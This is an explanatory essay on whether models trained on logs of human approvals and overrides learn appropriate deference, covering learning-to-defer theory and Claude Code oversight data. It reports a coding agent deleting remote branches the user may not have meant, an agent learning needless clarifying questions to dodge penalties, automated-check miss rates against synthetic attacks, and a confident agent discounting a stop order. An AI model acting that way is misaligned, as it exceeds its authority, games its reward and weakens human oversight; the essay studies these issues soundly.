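# Do models trained on human intervention data learn appropriate deference?

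## Intervention records and what appropriate deference means

People who supervise AI systems approve some of what the systems propose and refuse, correct or take over the rest. Software usually logs these decisions. An intervention record is a log of what an AI system did or proposed, whether it asked a human a question, and whether the human approved the action, paused it, overrode it or took over. Developers have begun to train models on these records, hoping the models will learn when to carry on alone and when to defer. Deference means letting a human's judgment decide in place of the system's own. The reviewer is the person whose decisions are recorded, who may be an ordinary user, a machine operator, a clinician or a paid overseer.

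It is not obvious what a model learns from intervention records. A record shows what reviewers did, but it may not show whether their decisions helped, and a model can learn to predict those decisions very well without learning much about whether they helped. This matters most when reviewers are tired, overcautious or badly informed, because a model trained on their decisions could learn their lapses along with their good judgment.

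Intervention records are plentiful for coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 working sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to the logging. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against a finished answer in about 46%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. Even these simple rates depend on whose sessions are counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on 500,000 sessions, found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

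### One request and the record it leaves

Programmers keep parallel versions of their code in branches. Local branches are stored on one person's machine, and remote branches are stored on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

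Suppose the agent had first shown the command and waited. The user could approve it, edit it so that it touched only local branches, refuse it, stop the agent halfway through, or take over and type the commands by hand. Products differ in which of these options they offer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some tools let the user change an action's parameters before approving it, and others let the user attach comments to an approval. Edits, refusals, stops and takeovers are overrides, meaning human decisions that replace or block what the system proposed. An escalation is the system's decision to stop and pass a case to a human. A prompt that a product setting triggers before every command is not an escalation, since the agent did not choose to ask.

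Anthropic's documentation for monitoring Claude Code lists the fields that the software can export for each such decision. If the user refuses the deletion, the record looks roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | the tool that runs shell commands |
| Command | the full delete command, if detailed logging is on |
| Decision | reject |
| Source of the decision | the user chose "No" at the prompt |
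| Permission mode | default, in which the agent asks before it runs commands |
| Time and request | a timestamp, and an identifier that links the event to the user's request |

The other responses fit this format less well. Where the software lets a reviewer rewrite a command, the decision is still recorded as "accept", and the change can be found only by comparing the original command with the one that ran. Dismissing the prompt without answering is recorded as a rejection, whatever the user's reason. If the user chooses not to be asked again, later matching commands in an interactive session are recorded as automatic decisions. If the user takes over in their own terminal, no decision event is recorded.

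None of the listed fields records the user's reason, so the record does not show whether the user read the command, recognised a colleague's branch in the list, or wanted to finish work. It also does not show what a rejected command would have done, or what rejecting an approved command would have prevented. Data from Baumann and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Users kept 65% of the lines the agent produced in sessions where it had written nearly all of the committed code, against 56% in sessions where the user and agent wrote the code jointly. The higher figure may reflect better output or less scrutiny.

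Researchers can log more than this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 400 tasks on websites together with an agent. They recorded every step, who took it and when, along with a snapshot of the page, and afterwards asked participants why they had stepped in. The answers supply some of the missing reasons, but the data still don't show how each task would have gone if nobody had intervened.

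### When deference is appropriate

The value of intervention is the expected outcome if the human steps in minus the expected outcome if the system continues, counting the drawbacks of each. Deference is appropriate when this value is above zero; otherwise the system should proceed. A system is timid if it defers or asks more often than this value justifies.

Some invented numbers for the branch example illustrate the definition. Suppose the command has a one in ten chance of deleting something the user wants to keep, and restoring it would take three hours. Going ahead without asking then loses the user 18 minutes on average. Answering a question takes the user one minute. If the user always spots the mistake when asked, the value of intervention is 17 minutes. If the user spots it half the time, the value falls to 8 minutes. If the user clicks through prompts and spots it one time in twenty,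 the question saves 0.9 minutes on average but takes one minute, so it is slightly worse than not asking.

These cases differ only in the reviewer; the action and the agent's doubt about it are the same. Appropriate deference therefore requires estimating how well the human will perform as well as how well the system will. The simplest formal treatments leave out the estimate of the human. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), an agent escalates when its probability of being right falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and questions, but the model defines the human's preference as the correct answer.

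Appropriate deference also depends on authority. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates a mobile phone, distinguishes two reasons to turn to the user. The instruction may be ambiguous, or the action may have a consequence that the agent has no right to accept on the user's behalf, such as a payment or a deletion. "Clean up old branches" raises both problems. An agent could be nearly certain that the user wants the remote branches gone and still lack permission to remove them. The definition can cover this only if acting without permission counts as a harm, and the log above contains no measure of that harm.

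### What a model could learn from the log

A model trained on many records like this one could learn the value of intervention, meaning when human involvement helps. It could learn the reviewer's habits, such as which prompts this person refuses, at what time of day, and after how many earlier prompts. Or it could learn yielding, the rule that whatever a human does is final.

Often these lessons lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the user, who has refused every remote deletion so far, reads the delete command, sees a colleague's unfinished work in the list and clicks "No". The refusal prevented a real loss, matched the user's usual behaviour and was an order from a human. A model that had learned any of the three lessons would stop here, so an observer couldn't tell from a log of only such cases which lesson the model had learned.

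Suppose a user has approved every branch command for a week, mostly without reading them, and the agent is about to delete forty remote branches. Thirty-nine hold changes that are already in the main code, and one holds the only copy of a colleague's work. A model that had learned the value of intervention would delete the thirty-nine and ask about the remaining branch by name, because the user will probably read a question about a single branch. A model that had learned the reviewer's habits would delete all forty without asking, since this reviewer never objects. A model that had learned yielding would show whatever prompt the product requires, treat the unread click as approval, and also delete all forty. If the user pressed stop partway through, the yielding model would stop at once. The model that had learned the reviewer's habits would only register a wrong prediction, because learning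 to predict what people do doesn't teach a model to obey them.

In practice, an automated system can mistake approval of a past action for permission to take a new one. Anthropic built an automated check that reviews Claude Code's commands in place of a human. In most of the failures its engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated some sign of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as permission for the current one. The check follows written instructions and did not learn its rules from approval logs, so it is only a loose parallel to a model trained on intervention data.

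Habits also differ between people doing the same work. In Guo and colleagues' data, half of the tasks were the same for all 20 participants, but the participants fell into four styles. Some rarely intervened, some intervened often and traded control back and forth, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some intervened late and kept control to the end. A model of intervention habits would learn something quite different from each group's records.

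### How training turns records into behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already had general training and adjust it to reproduce example answers. Guo and colleagues did this with their web records. At each step, the model saw the task so far and the agent's next proposed action, and it learned to output either "ask the user" or "continue" according to whether the human reviewer had stepped in. This trains the model to match the reviewer's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was wise.

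Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score, called a reward, instead of examples. The model tries actions, and training makes the ones that earned high rewards more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model this way on users' choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It had learned when to hold back, judged by what users accept, but the simplified reward doesn't measure whether the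 accepted code was correct. Rewards can also make a model too cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a later Cursor agent learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid penalties for risky edits.

A model that decides when to ask a human can err by asking needlessly (a false positive) or by acting when it should have asked (a false negative). Anthropic's automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 17% of 52 commands that had overstepped. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the command or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include a harmful command that everyone approved and nobody noticed. If the reviewer's decision is the standard, asking about a harmful action that the reviewer approved counts as a false positive, even though the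 model was right to ask when judged by the value of intervention.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events it gives a 75% chance should happen about 75% of the time. Averages can hide poor calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low in some loan decisions and 27 points too high in some judgments of toxic comments. A model can also be calibrated about one outcome but not another. It could predict perfectly how often a reviewer will refuse a deletion but be unable to predict how often the refusal helps.

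### The argument for learning deference from records

The case for this kind of training is easy to see. Guo and colleagues expect that a model which anticipates interventions can head off preventable mistakes and spare people unnecessary interruptions. People already show, thousands of times a day, where they want a say, and nobody has to write down rules for it. To get from there to the conclusion that a model trained on intervention records will learn appropriate deference, one needs five premises:

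1. Reviewers intervene where intervention helps.
2. The records hold enough to show why they intervened.
3. The learner recovers those reasons and not merely the reviewers' habits.
4. The learned rule still works once the model acts on it and people adapt to the model.
5. The rule carries over to cases in which the model thinks it knows better than the human.

The first claim is about people. In the branch example, it means that users stop deletions that would destroy work and let the others pass. People give mixed reasons for stepping in. Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons for interruptions of Claude Code. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help.

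The second premise is that the log lets a learner distinguish a refusal that saved a colleague's branch from one made because the user was about to leave for lunch. The third is that the learner picks up this distinction in training. Even a log that separates these cases may allow a shortcut. For instance, refusals may cluster on commands containing "delete" and come mostly from one cautious user, and a learner that relies on those patterns can still score well on similar data.

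The fourth premise concerns change over time. A model that asks less often changes what its users see, how closely they watch and what the next batch of records contains. Users also change anyway as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default on most subscription plans, after finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of proposed plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Research has mostly covered shorter periods. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on the subject, of which 11 observed more than a single episode and seven dealt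 with people and AI adapting to each other.

The fifth premise concerns an agent that is sure the branches are dead when the user tells it to stop. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown from authorised humans, even when the system expects to do better by continuing. If the agent has learned to estimate the value of intervention and is confident that it is right, it will estimate that value as low here. For the argument to hold, the agent must also have learned something from the records that makes it stop anyway.

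## The optimal rule for handing a decision to a human

Researchers in a branch of machine learning called learning to defer train a predictor together with a rule that sends some cases to a human expert. They have derived the best possible rule and proved when training will find it. Their proofs also show what data the learner needs, so one can check whether a record of human interventions contains that data.

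The usual setting is classification, in which every case has one true answer from a fixed list. For example, a chest X-ray either shows pneumonia or it doesn't. The model can answer or pass the case to the human, whose answer is final. The branch example from the first section fits this setting if each proposed command counts as a case and the possible answers are "run it" and "don't run it".

### Scoring the model and the human together

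Training usually means searching for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a mistake is. In an older approach, rejection learning, a model could decline to answer and paid the same fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with the loss from whatever the human then decides. With a cost for asking included, the quantity to minimise is

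E[(1 − r) · loss(model) + r · (loss(human) + c)]

E stands for the average over all cases. r is 0 when the model answers and 1 when it passes the case to the human, so only one of the two terms counts in each case. Loss(model) and loss(human) measure the model's and the human's answers against the true answer. The penalty for asking, c, is in the same units as the losses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, c = 0.05 means asking twenty times is as bad as one error.

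The formula treats the human as a fixed part of the system that training can't improve, but the human may have information the model lacks. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the unpigmented kind. Under rejection learning, the model would decline all such cases. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Rejection learning is the special case of the formula in which the human's loss is the same on every example. The escalation model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju belongs to that special case because it treats the human's preference as the correct answer.

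### Deriving the rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises this loss when every error costs 1. The rule can treat each case separately, so we can compare the two options on a single case x, where x is everything the model can see. Let q be the probability that the model's best answer to x is right, and a the probability that the human's answer is right.

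If the model answers, the expected loss is 1 − q. If the human answers, it is 1 − a + c. Deferring is better when 1 − a + c is less than 1 − q, which rearranges to

a − c > q

The model should therefore defer when the human's chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds its own. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule without a penalty and remarked that one is easy to add. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states the rule with a penalty c, so the human's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least c.

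Suppose the model is right with probability 80%, the human is right with probability 90%, and deferring adds 0.05 to the loss. Answering alone has an expected loss of 0.20, while deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the model should defer. If the model is instead right with probability 95%, answering alone has an expected loss of only 0.05, so the model should answer. With this human, the model should defer when its probability of being right is below 85%.

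The difference a − q − c is the value of intervention from the first section, measured in errors avoided. If some errors are more serious than others, the general form of the loss can weight each one separately, for instance by the minutes of work lost, as in the branch example.

Both probabilities refer to the particular case. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time about shell commands, and for a shell command the rule should use the 60%. The rule also assumes that a is fixed for each case, although people's accuracy can change depending on which cases they are sent. Finally, the rule gives human judgment no special weight, so the model stops deferring on any type of case where it becomes better than the human. This matters a great deal for corrigibility.

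### Why training needs a substitute loss

One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and compare their probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag point out a weakness in this method, which is that a classifier trained alone is fitted to all cases, including those the human will end up handling. They describe a population with two groups, in which the human is perfect on the larger one. A linear classifier fitted to both groups together will do poorly on each, so it is better to ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues later analysed the benefit of such complementary training mathematically in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022).

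Training both parts together means minimising the joint loss, which is hard to do directly. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each following the slope of the loss downward. But a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the joint loss stays flat and has no slope to follow. When a decision does flip, the loss jumps.

A better search method would not solve the problem in general either. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied the simplest version, in which the classifier and the deferral rule are both straight-line boundaries and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair even slightly better than a coin toss, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Without deferral, finding a perfect straight-line classifier is easy if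 one exists. Deferral makes the problem hard because the two boundaries must be found together, and the right place for each depends on the other. The paper also gives an exact search method that is feasible for problems of moderate size.

Most researchers instead minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. The network produces a score for each possible answer and one for deferring, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write s(y) for the share of the true answer and s(defer) for the share of deferring, and let t be 1 if the human got this case right and 0 if not. The surrogate is

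−log s(y) − t · log s(defer)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, which falls as the true answer's share rises. The second term falls as the share of deferring rises, but it applies only to cases the human got right. On those cases there is a tradeoff between the two terms, because both shares come from the same total.

The example above shows why this works. Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities 80% and 20%, and the human is right 90% of the time. Averaged over many such cases, the surrogate puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two answers and 0.9 on deferring. A loss of this form is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1.9, so the best shares are about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. Deferring has the largest share, so the model defers. Dividing by 1.9 doesn't change the order of the options, so picking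 the largest share gives the same decision as comparing a with q.

### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the loss it replaces. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, the first such proof for deferral with more than two classes. If training fully minimises the surrogate, the model makes the same decisions as the optimal rule.

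The guarantee assumes a model that can represent any function, and it applies to averages over the whole population of cases, which a finite sample only approximates. One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments shows how much these assumptions can matter. In 200 simulated problems with linear models, their consistent surrogate did no better than training the two parts separately. An altered version, which the consistency proof does not cover, ignored the true answer on cases the human got right and beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average.

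Joint training helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten classes, the team was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% with separate training. Mozannar and Sontag also used crowdworkers' labels for small photographs to simulate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained model classified about half of the images itself, and the team reached 96.3%. With separate training, the team reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

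### Scores that are not probabilities

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the softmax surrogate, though consistent, can produce estimates of the human's accuracy above 100%. At the optimum, the share for deferring, s(defer), equals a / (1 + a), where a is the human's accuracy, so a can be recovered as s(defer) / (1 − s(defer)). In the example, this gives 0.474 / 0.526, or 0.9, which is correct. Even a human who is always right should produce a share of only one half, but softmax can output a larger one. A share of 0.6, for instance, gives an estimated accuracy of 150%.

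Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of image and guessed on the other five. On 39.4% of the test images, the trained model estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100%. When they capped those estimates at 100%, the remaining estimates still differed from the expert's observed accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

A model with bad probabilities can still decide correctly if it only has to pick the largest share, but the errors matter when somebody needs the probabilities themselves. Suppose a company trains a model with no penalty for asking a human and later adds a penalty of 0.12. If the human has a 90% chance of being right and the model has an 80% chance, the model should not ask, because asking raises the chance of a correct decision by only 0.10. Working that out requires both probabilities.

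To address this, Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single division into shares with separate yes-or-no questions, an approach called one-vs-all. The model estimates a separate probability for each class and another that the human will be right. These probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the last one can take any value from 0 to 1. This loss is also consistent, and in the same simulation the average gap fell to 3.0 points. One drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

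Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the fault affects any surrogate of this general type that treats the classes and the deferral option interchangeably, whether or not it uses softmax. Only one class is correct, so the class probabilities must add up to 1, but the human's accuracy can be high or low whatever those probabilities are. The paper's surrogate keeps softmax for the classes and estimates the human's accuracy with a separate function that stays between 0 and 1.

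### Guarantees for models of limited size

Consistency assumes an unlimited choice of models, whereas a developer always works with a particular kind. Realizable consistency is a guarantee for that situation. It holds if, whenever some model of the developer's chosen kind would make the team perfect, minimising the surrogate among models of that kind finds a perfect one. Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither the softmax surrogate nor the one-vs-all surrogate has this property. They proposed another:

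−2 · log(s(y) + t · s(defer))

On a case the human gets right, this loss depends only on the combined probability the model gives to the true answer and to deferring. The model can put all the probability on deferring without learning to predict the answer, so training can focus on cases the human gets wrong. The earlier softmax surrogate still penalizes the model for giving the true answer a low probability, even when the human is right.

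Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. No surrogate was known to have both properties until Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, that this one does. They also identified surrogates with both properties for costs of any form.

### Underfitting

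A classifier underfits when it learns less than its data would allow. In learning to defer, one cause is the cost of asking. The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate weights each option by the highest cost of any option on that case minus the option's own cost. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, asking costs 0.05, and the human gets a case wrong. Deferring then costs 1.05, the highest of all. The true class gets a weight of 1.05, and each of the 999 wrong classes gets 0.05, which adds up to about 50. On such a case, the training signal for the right answer almost disappears. Liu and colleagues recount that researchers had identified this effect and found remedies for it by 2024.

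Liu and colleagues found that underfitting returns when the model can choose among several experts, even if asking is free. In the usual extension of the softmax surrogate, every expert who gets a case right adds a weight. With one expert who is right 75% of the time, class probabilities of 80% and 20% become shares of 0.46 and 0.11. With twenty such experts, the weights add up to 16 and the shares shrink to 0.05 and 0.0125. The right class still has the larger share, but the gap is so small that a network trained on limited data may confuse the two.

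Adding experts can raise a team's error rate, even though the model is in principle free to ignore them. Liu and colleagues added simulated specialists in dog breeds to an image classifier. As the number of specialists rose from four to twenty, the team's error rate went from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax surrogate and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. Their remedy, PiCCE, adds a weight for only one expert per case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. With PiCCE, the error rates at twenty specialists were 41.3% for softmax and 42.3% for one-vs-all.

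Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, showed that this remedy has a defect of its own. When two experts are both right, PiCCE raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's. A small early lead can become permanent, and an expert with a rare skill may never get a case. Their alternative, which they call a decoupled loss, trains a softmax classifier and, separately for each expert, an estimate of how likely that expert is to be right. They compared the share of correct team answers on two sets of small photographs, one with simulated experts and one with real crowdworkers' answers:

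| Training loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 20 human answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax surrogate | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax (Cao and colleagues) | 86.0% | 78.3% | 95.3% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% |

The choice of loss changed results by up to 20 points with the simulated experts, who were made largely redundant to bring out the faults of the older losses. With real people's answers, it changed results by less than one point, and every method was far better than the classifier alone. The columns are not strictly comparable because the model and training also differed, but the results suggest that the choice of loss may matter less in practice than the simulations imply.

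If the classifier and the estimates of the experts use separate networks, using the decoupled loss amounts to training the two parts independently and comparing their probabilities, an early method that Mozannar and Sontag criticised in 2020. Montreuil and colleagues found that sharing a network between the parts improved results by less than half a percentage point. Mozannar and Sontag's criticism still applies to small models and small datasets, where a classifier has to give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others.

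### The data that the theory requires

All of these losses require, for each training case, the true answer y and either the human's answer or whether it was right. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the true answer and the human's answer are separate, even when both come from people. In their X-ray example, the true answer might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the human's answer comes from a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus.

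Such data are expensive, and researchers often do without them. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Other researchers have found ways to use fewer human answers. In their crowdworker experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only about 5,000 training images. They trained a model on these to predict when the annotator would err, and used its predictions for another 50,000 images, though those images all had true labels. Charusaie and colleagues designed methods for choosing which cases to show the human, so that fewer are needed.

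*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from less feedback. It learns while in use and gets feedback only on the option it chose. If it answers, the feedback shows whether its answer was right, and if it defers, whether the expert was right. To make up for the missing feedback, the algorithm sometimes picks an option at random. Under the paper's assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero, but slowly. In the general case, halving the guaranteed limit on that shortfall takes eight times as many cases. For a coding agent, picking at random would sometimes mean running a deletion that it had good reason to ask about.

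Another approach is to reweight incomplete records. If a type of observation had a one in two chance of being made, each one made counts double, to stand in for a missing one. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, used this method where training reveals only some of the information an expert could have consulted. They state that the loss is unbiased when the chance of each observation is known, is above zero and, given what the learner can already see, doesn't depend on the true answer or on the results of the options. Human interventions are unlikely to meet the last condition. A user who notices a colleague's name in a list of branches is more likely to step in because the deletion would do harm, and the log doesn't show what the user noticed.

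An ordinary intervention record usually doesn't contain both the human's answer and the true answer in full. When the agent runs a command without asking, the log contains no human answer. When the user refuses a command, the log contains a human answer but not the true one, because the command never ran. When the user approves a command, it runs and any damage may come to light, but the user gave that approval after seeing the agent's proposal, perhaps without reading it. The theory requires the answer the human would give when deciding the case. Mozannar and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on an AI system's suggestions when these are wrong, so an approval can easily differ from that answer.

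A model trained only to predict interventions, as Guo and colleagues' was, minimises a different loss. With enough data, it will learn the probability that a reviewer steps in on a given case. The optimal rule needs a − q − c, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose an agent proposes two types of action and asking costs 0.05:

- Branch deletions are right 95% of the time. A nervous user refuses 40% of them, good and bad alike, and so decides correctly only 59% of the time. The value of intervention is 0.59 − 0.95 − 0.05 = −0.41.
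- Changes to a settings file are right 80% of the time. The user refuses 15% of them, all of them harmful, and so decides correctly 95% of the time. The value of intervention is 0.95 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.10.

The agent should ask about settings but not about deletions. A perfect imitator would predict a 40% chance of intervention on deletions and 15% on settings. If it asked whenever the predicted chance exceeded a threshold, any threshold low enough to make it ask about settings would make it ask about deletions too. More records of the same kind would not help, because the imitator's predictions are already exact. The proofs of consistency therefore do not apply to a model that only imitates interventions. To use them, a developer would have to collect the missing answers for at least some cases, for instance by asking users which branches they want to delete before showing them the agent's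 list, and by checking later whether anyone needed what was deleted.

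## How reliable human approvals and overrides are

If reviewers nearly always stepped in at the right moments, a model that predicted their interventions would also predict fairly well when intervention helps. The first of the five premises is that they do, but tests of it have produced widely varying results. Some reviewers catch errors that the software could not have caught by itself, while others overrule good recommendations or approve almost anything. Much seems to depend on whether the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, and on how many decisions the reviewer has to make.

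### Approving commands one at a time

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment, where they had to respond to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest.

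Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that the check let through. Using both the testers and the check would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

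The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though part of the fall may also reflect which testers got that far, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A developer who recognises a colleague's branch in a delete command may well pay more attention. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side.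 The check probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, though, because it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless commands in Anthropic's earlier sample of real commands.

Data from ordinary users are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they don't read the prompts or that most commands are harmless. Their settings are more informative. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run any shell command, or in practice almost any, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

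Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

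Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan usually sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts work, whereas dozens of permission prompts can arrive in the middle of a task. The higher rejection rate suggests that users who approve commands with little scrutiny are still willing to refuse an agent when they stop to consider what it proposes. It doesn't prove that they judge plans well, because plans may simply give them more to disagree with. Still, a developer choosing which decisions to train on would have reason to prefer those about plans.

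### What a model would learn from those approvals

If a model trained on the testers' decisions imitated them perfectly, it would approve about 86% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did. If it could see how many prompts had come before, it would also learn to be laxer late in a session, because that would make its predictions more accurate.

A model that always chose the most likely response could do even worse. Approval was far more likely than refusal at every stage of a session, so the model would approve every dangerous command unless it could predict refusals from the tester or the command. The usual measure of accuracy would not reveal this problem, because real users approve 97% of prompts and a model that approves everything would therefore score 97%.

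Rough arithmetic suggests that a model could learn very little about danger from users' rare refusals. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an invented figure, and that users refuse 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Out of 100,000 prompts, users would refuse about 3,000, but only about 14 of those refusals would concern a dangerous command. Users would approve the other 86 dangerous commands, which would label them as acceptable. Many of the remaining refusals may still have been useful, for instance because the user wanted the work done another way, so a model trained on them could learn a good deal about users' preferences.

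The automated check instead follows written rules that distinguish secrets from other data and specify where each may go. It should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the check also receives the current state of the code, which a person clicking through prompts may not have looked up. Its advantage over the testers therefore comes partly from better information and partly from rules that people wrote while thinking about danger rather than about finishing a task.

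Anthropic did not compare the check with a model trained on approvals, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap a better learner could close. However, the way Anthropic improved the check suggests what information such a model might lack. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had got through. Anthropic then gave the check more context about the systems it was protecting, and the check's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That kind of correction requires knowing which approvals were wrong, which an ordinary approval log doesn't record.

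### How oversight changes with experience

The testers' sessions covered only an afternoon, but people also change how they supervise an agent over months. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users rely on fully automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

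Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. The default settings push new users towards approving each action. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike the tool probably give up long before their 750th session, which would mean the most experienced users were never typical. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release. The figures don't measure whether the interruptions were well judged.

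A model trained on these records will misinterpret them if it doesn't account for how experienced each user is. A new user's supervision appears in the log as approvals, while much of an experienced user's supervision isn't recorded. When there is no entry, the user may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or nobody may have been watching. Users interrupt without being prompted, and doing so takes some effort, so an interruption probably carries more information than a click on a prompt.

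Human involvement also seems to be less common on harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not.

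### Judges and managers who overrule a score

Records from coding agents rarely show how a case would have turned out without the override. Courts and employers sometimes have later outcomes to compare with a decision, and economists have used those outcomes to measure whether overrides helped.

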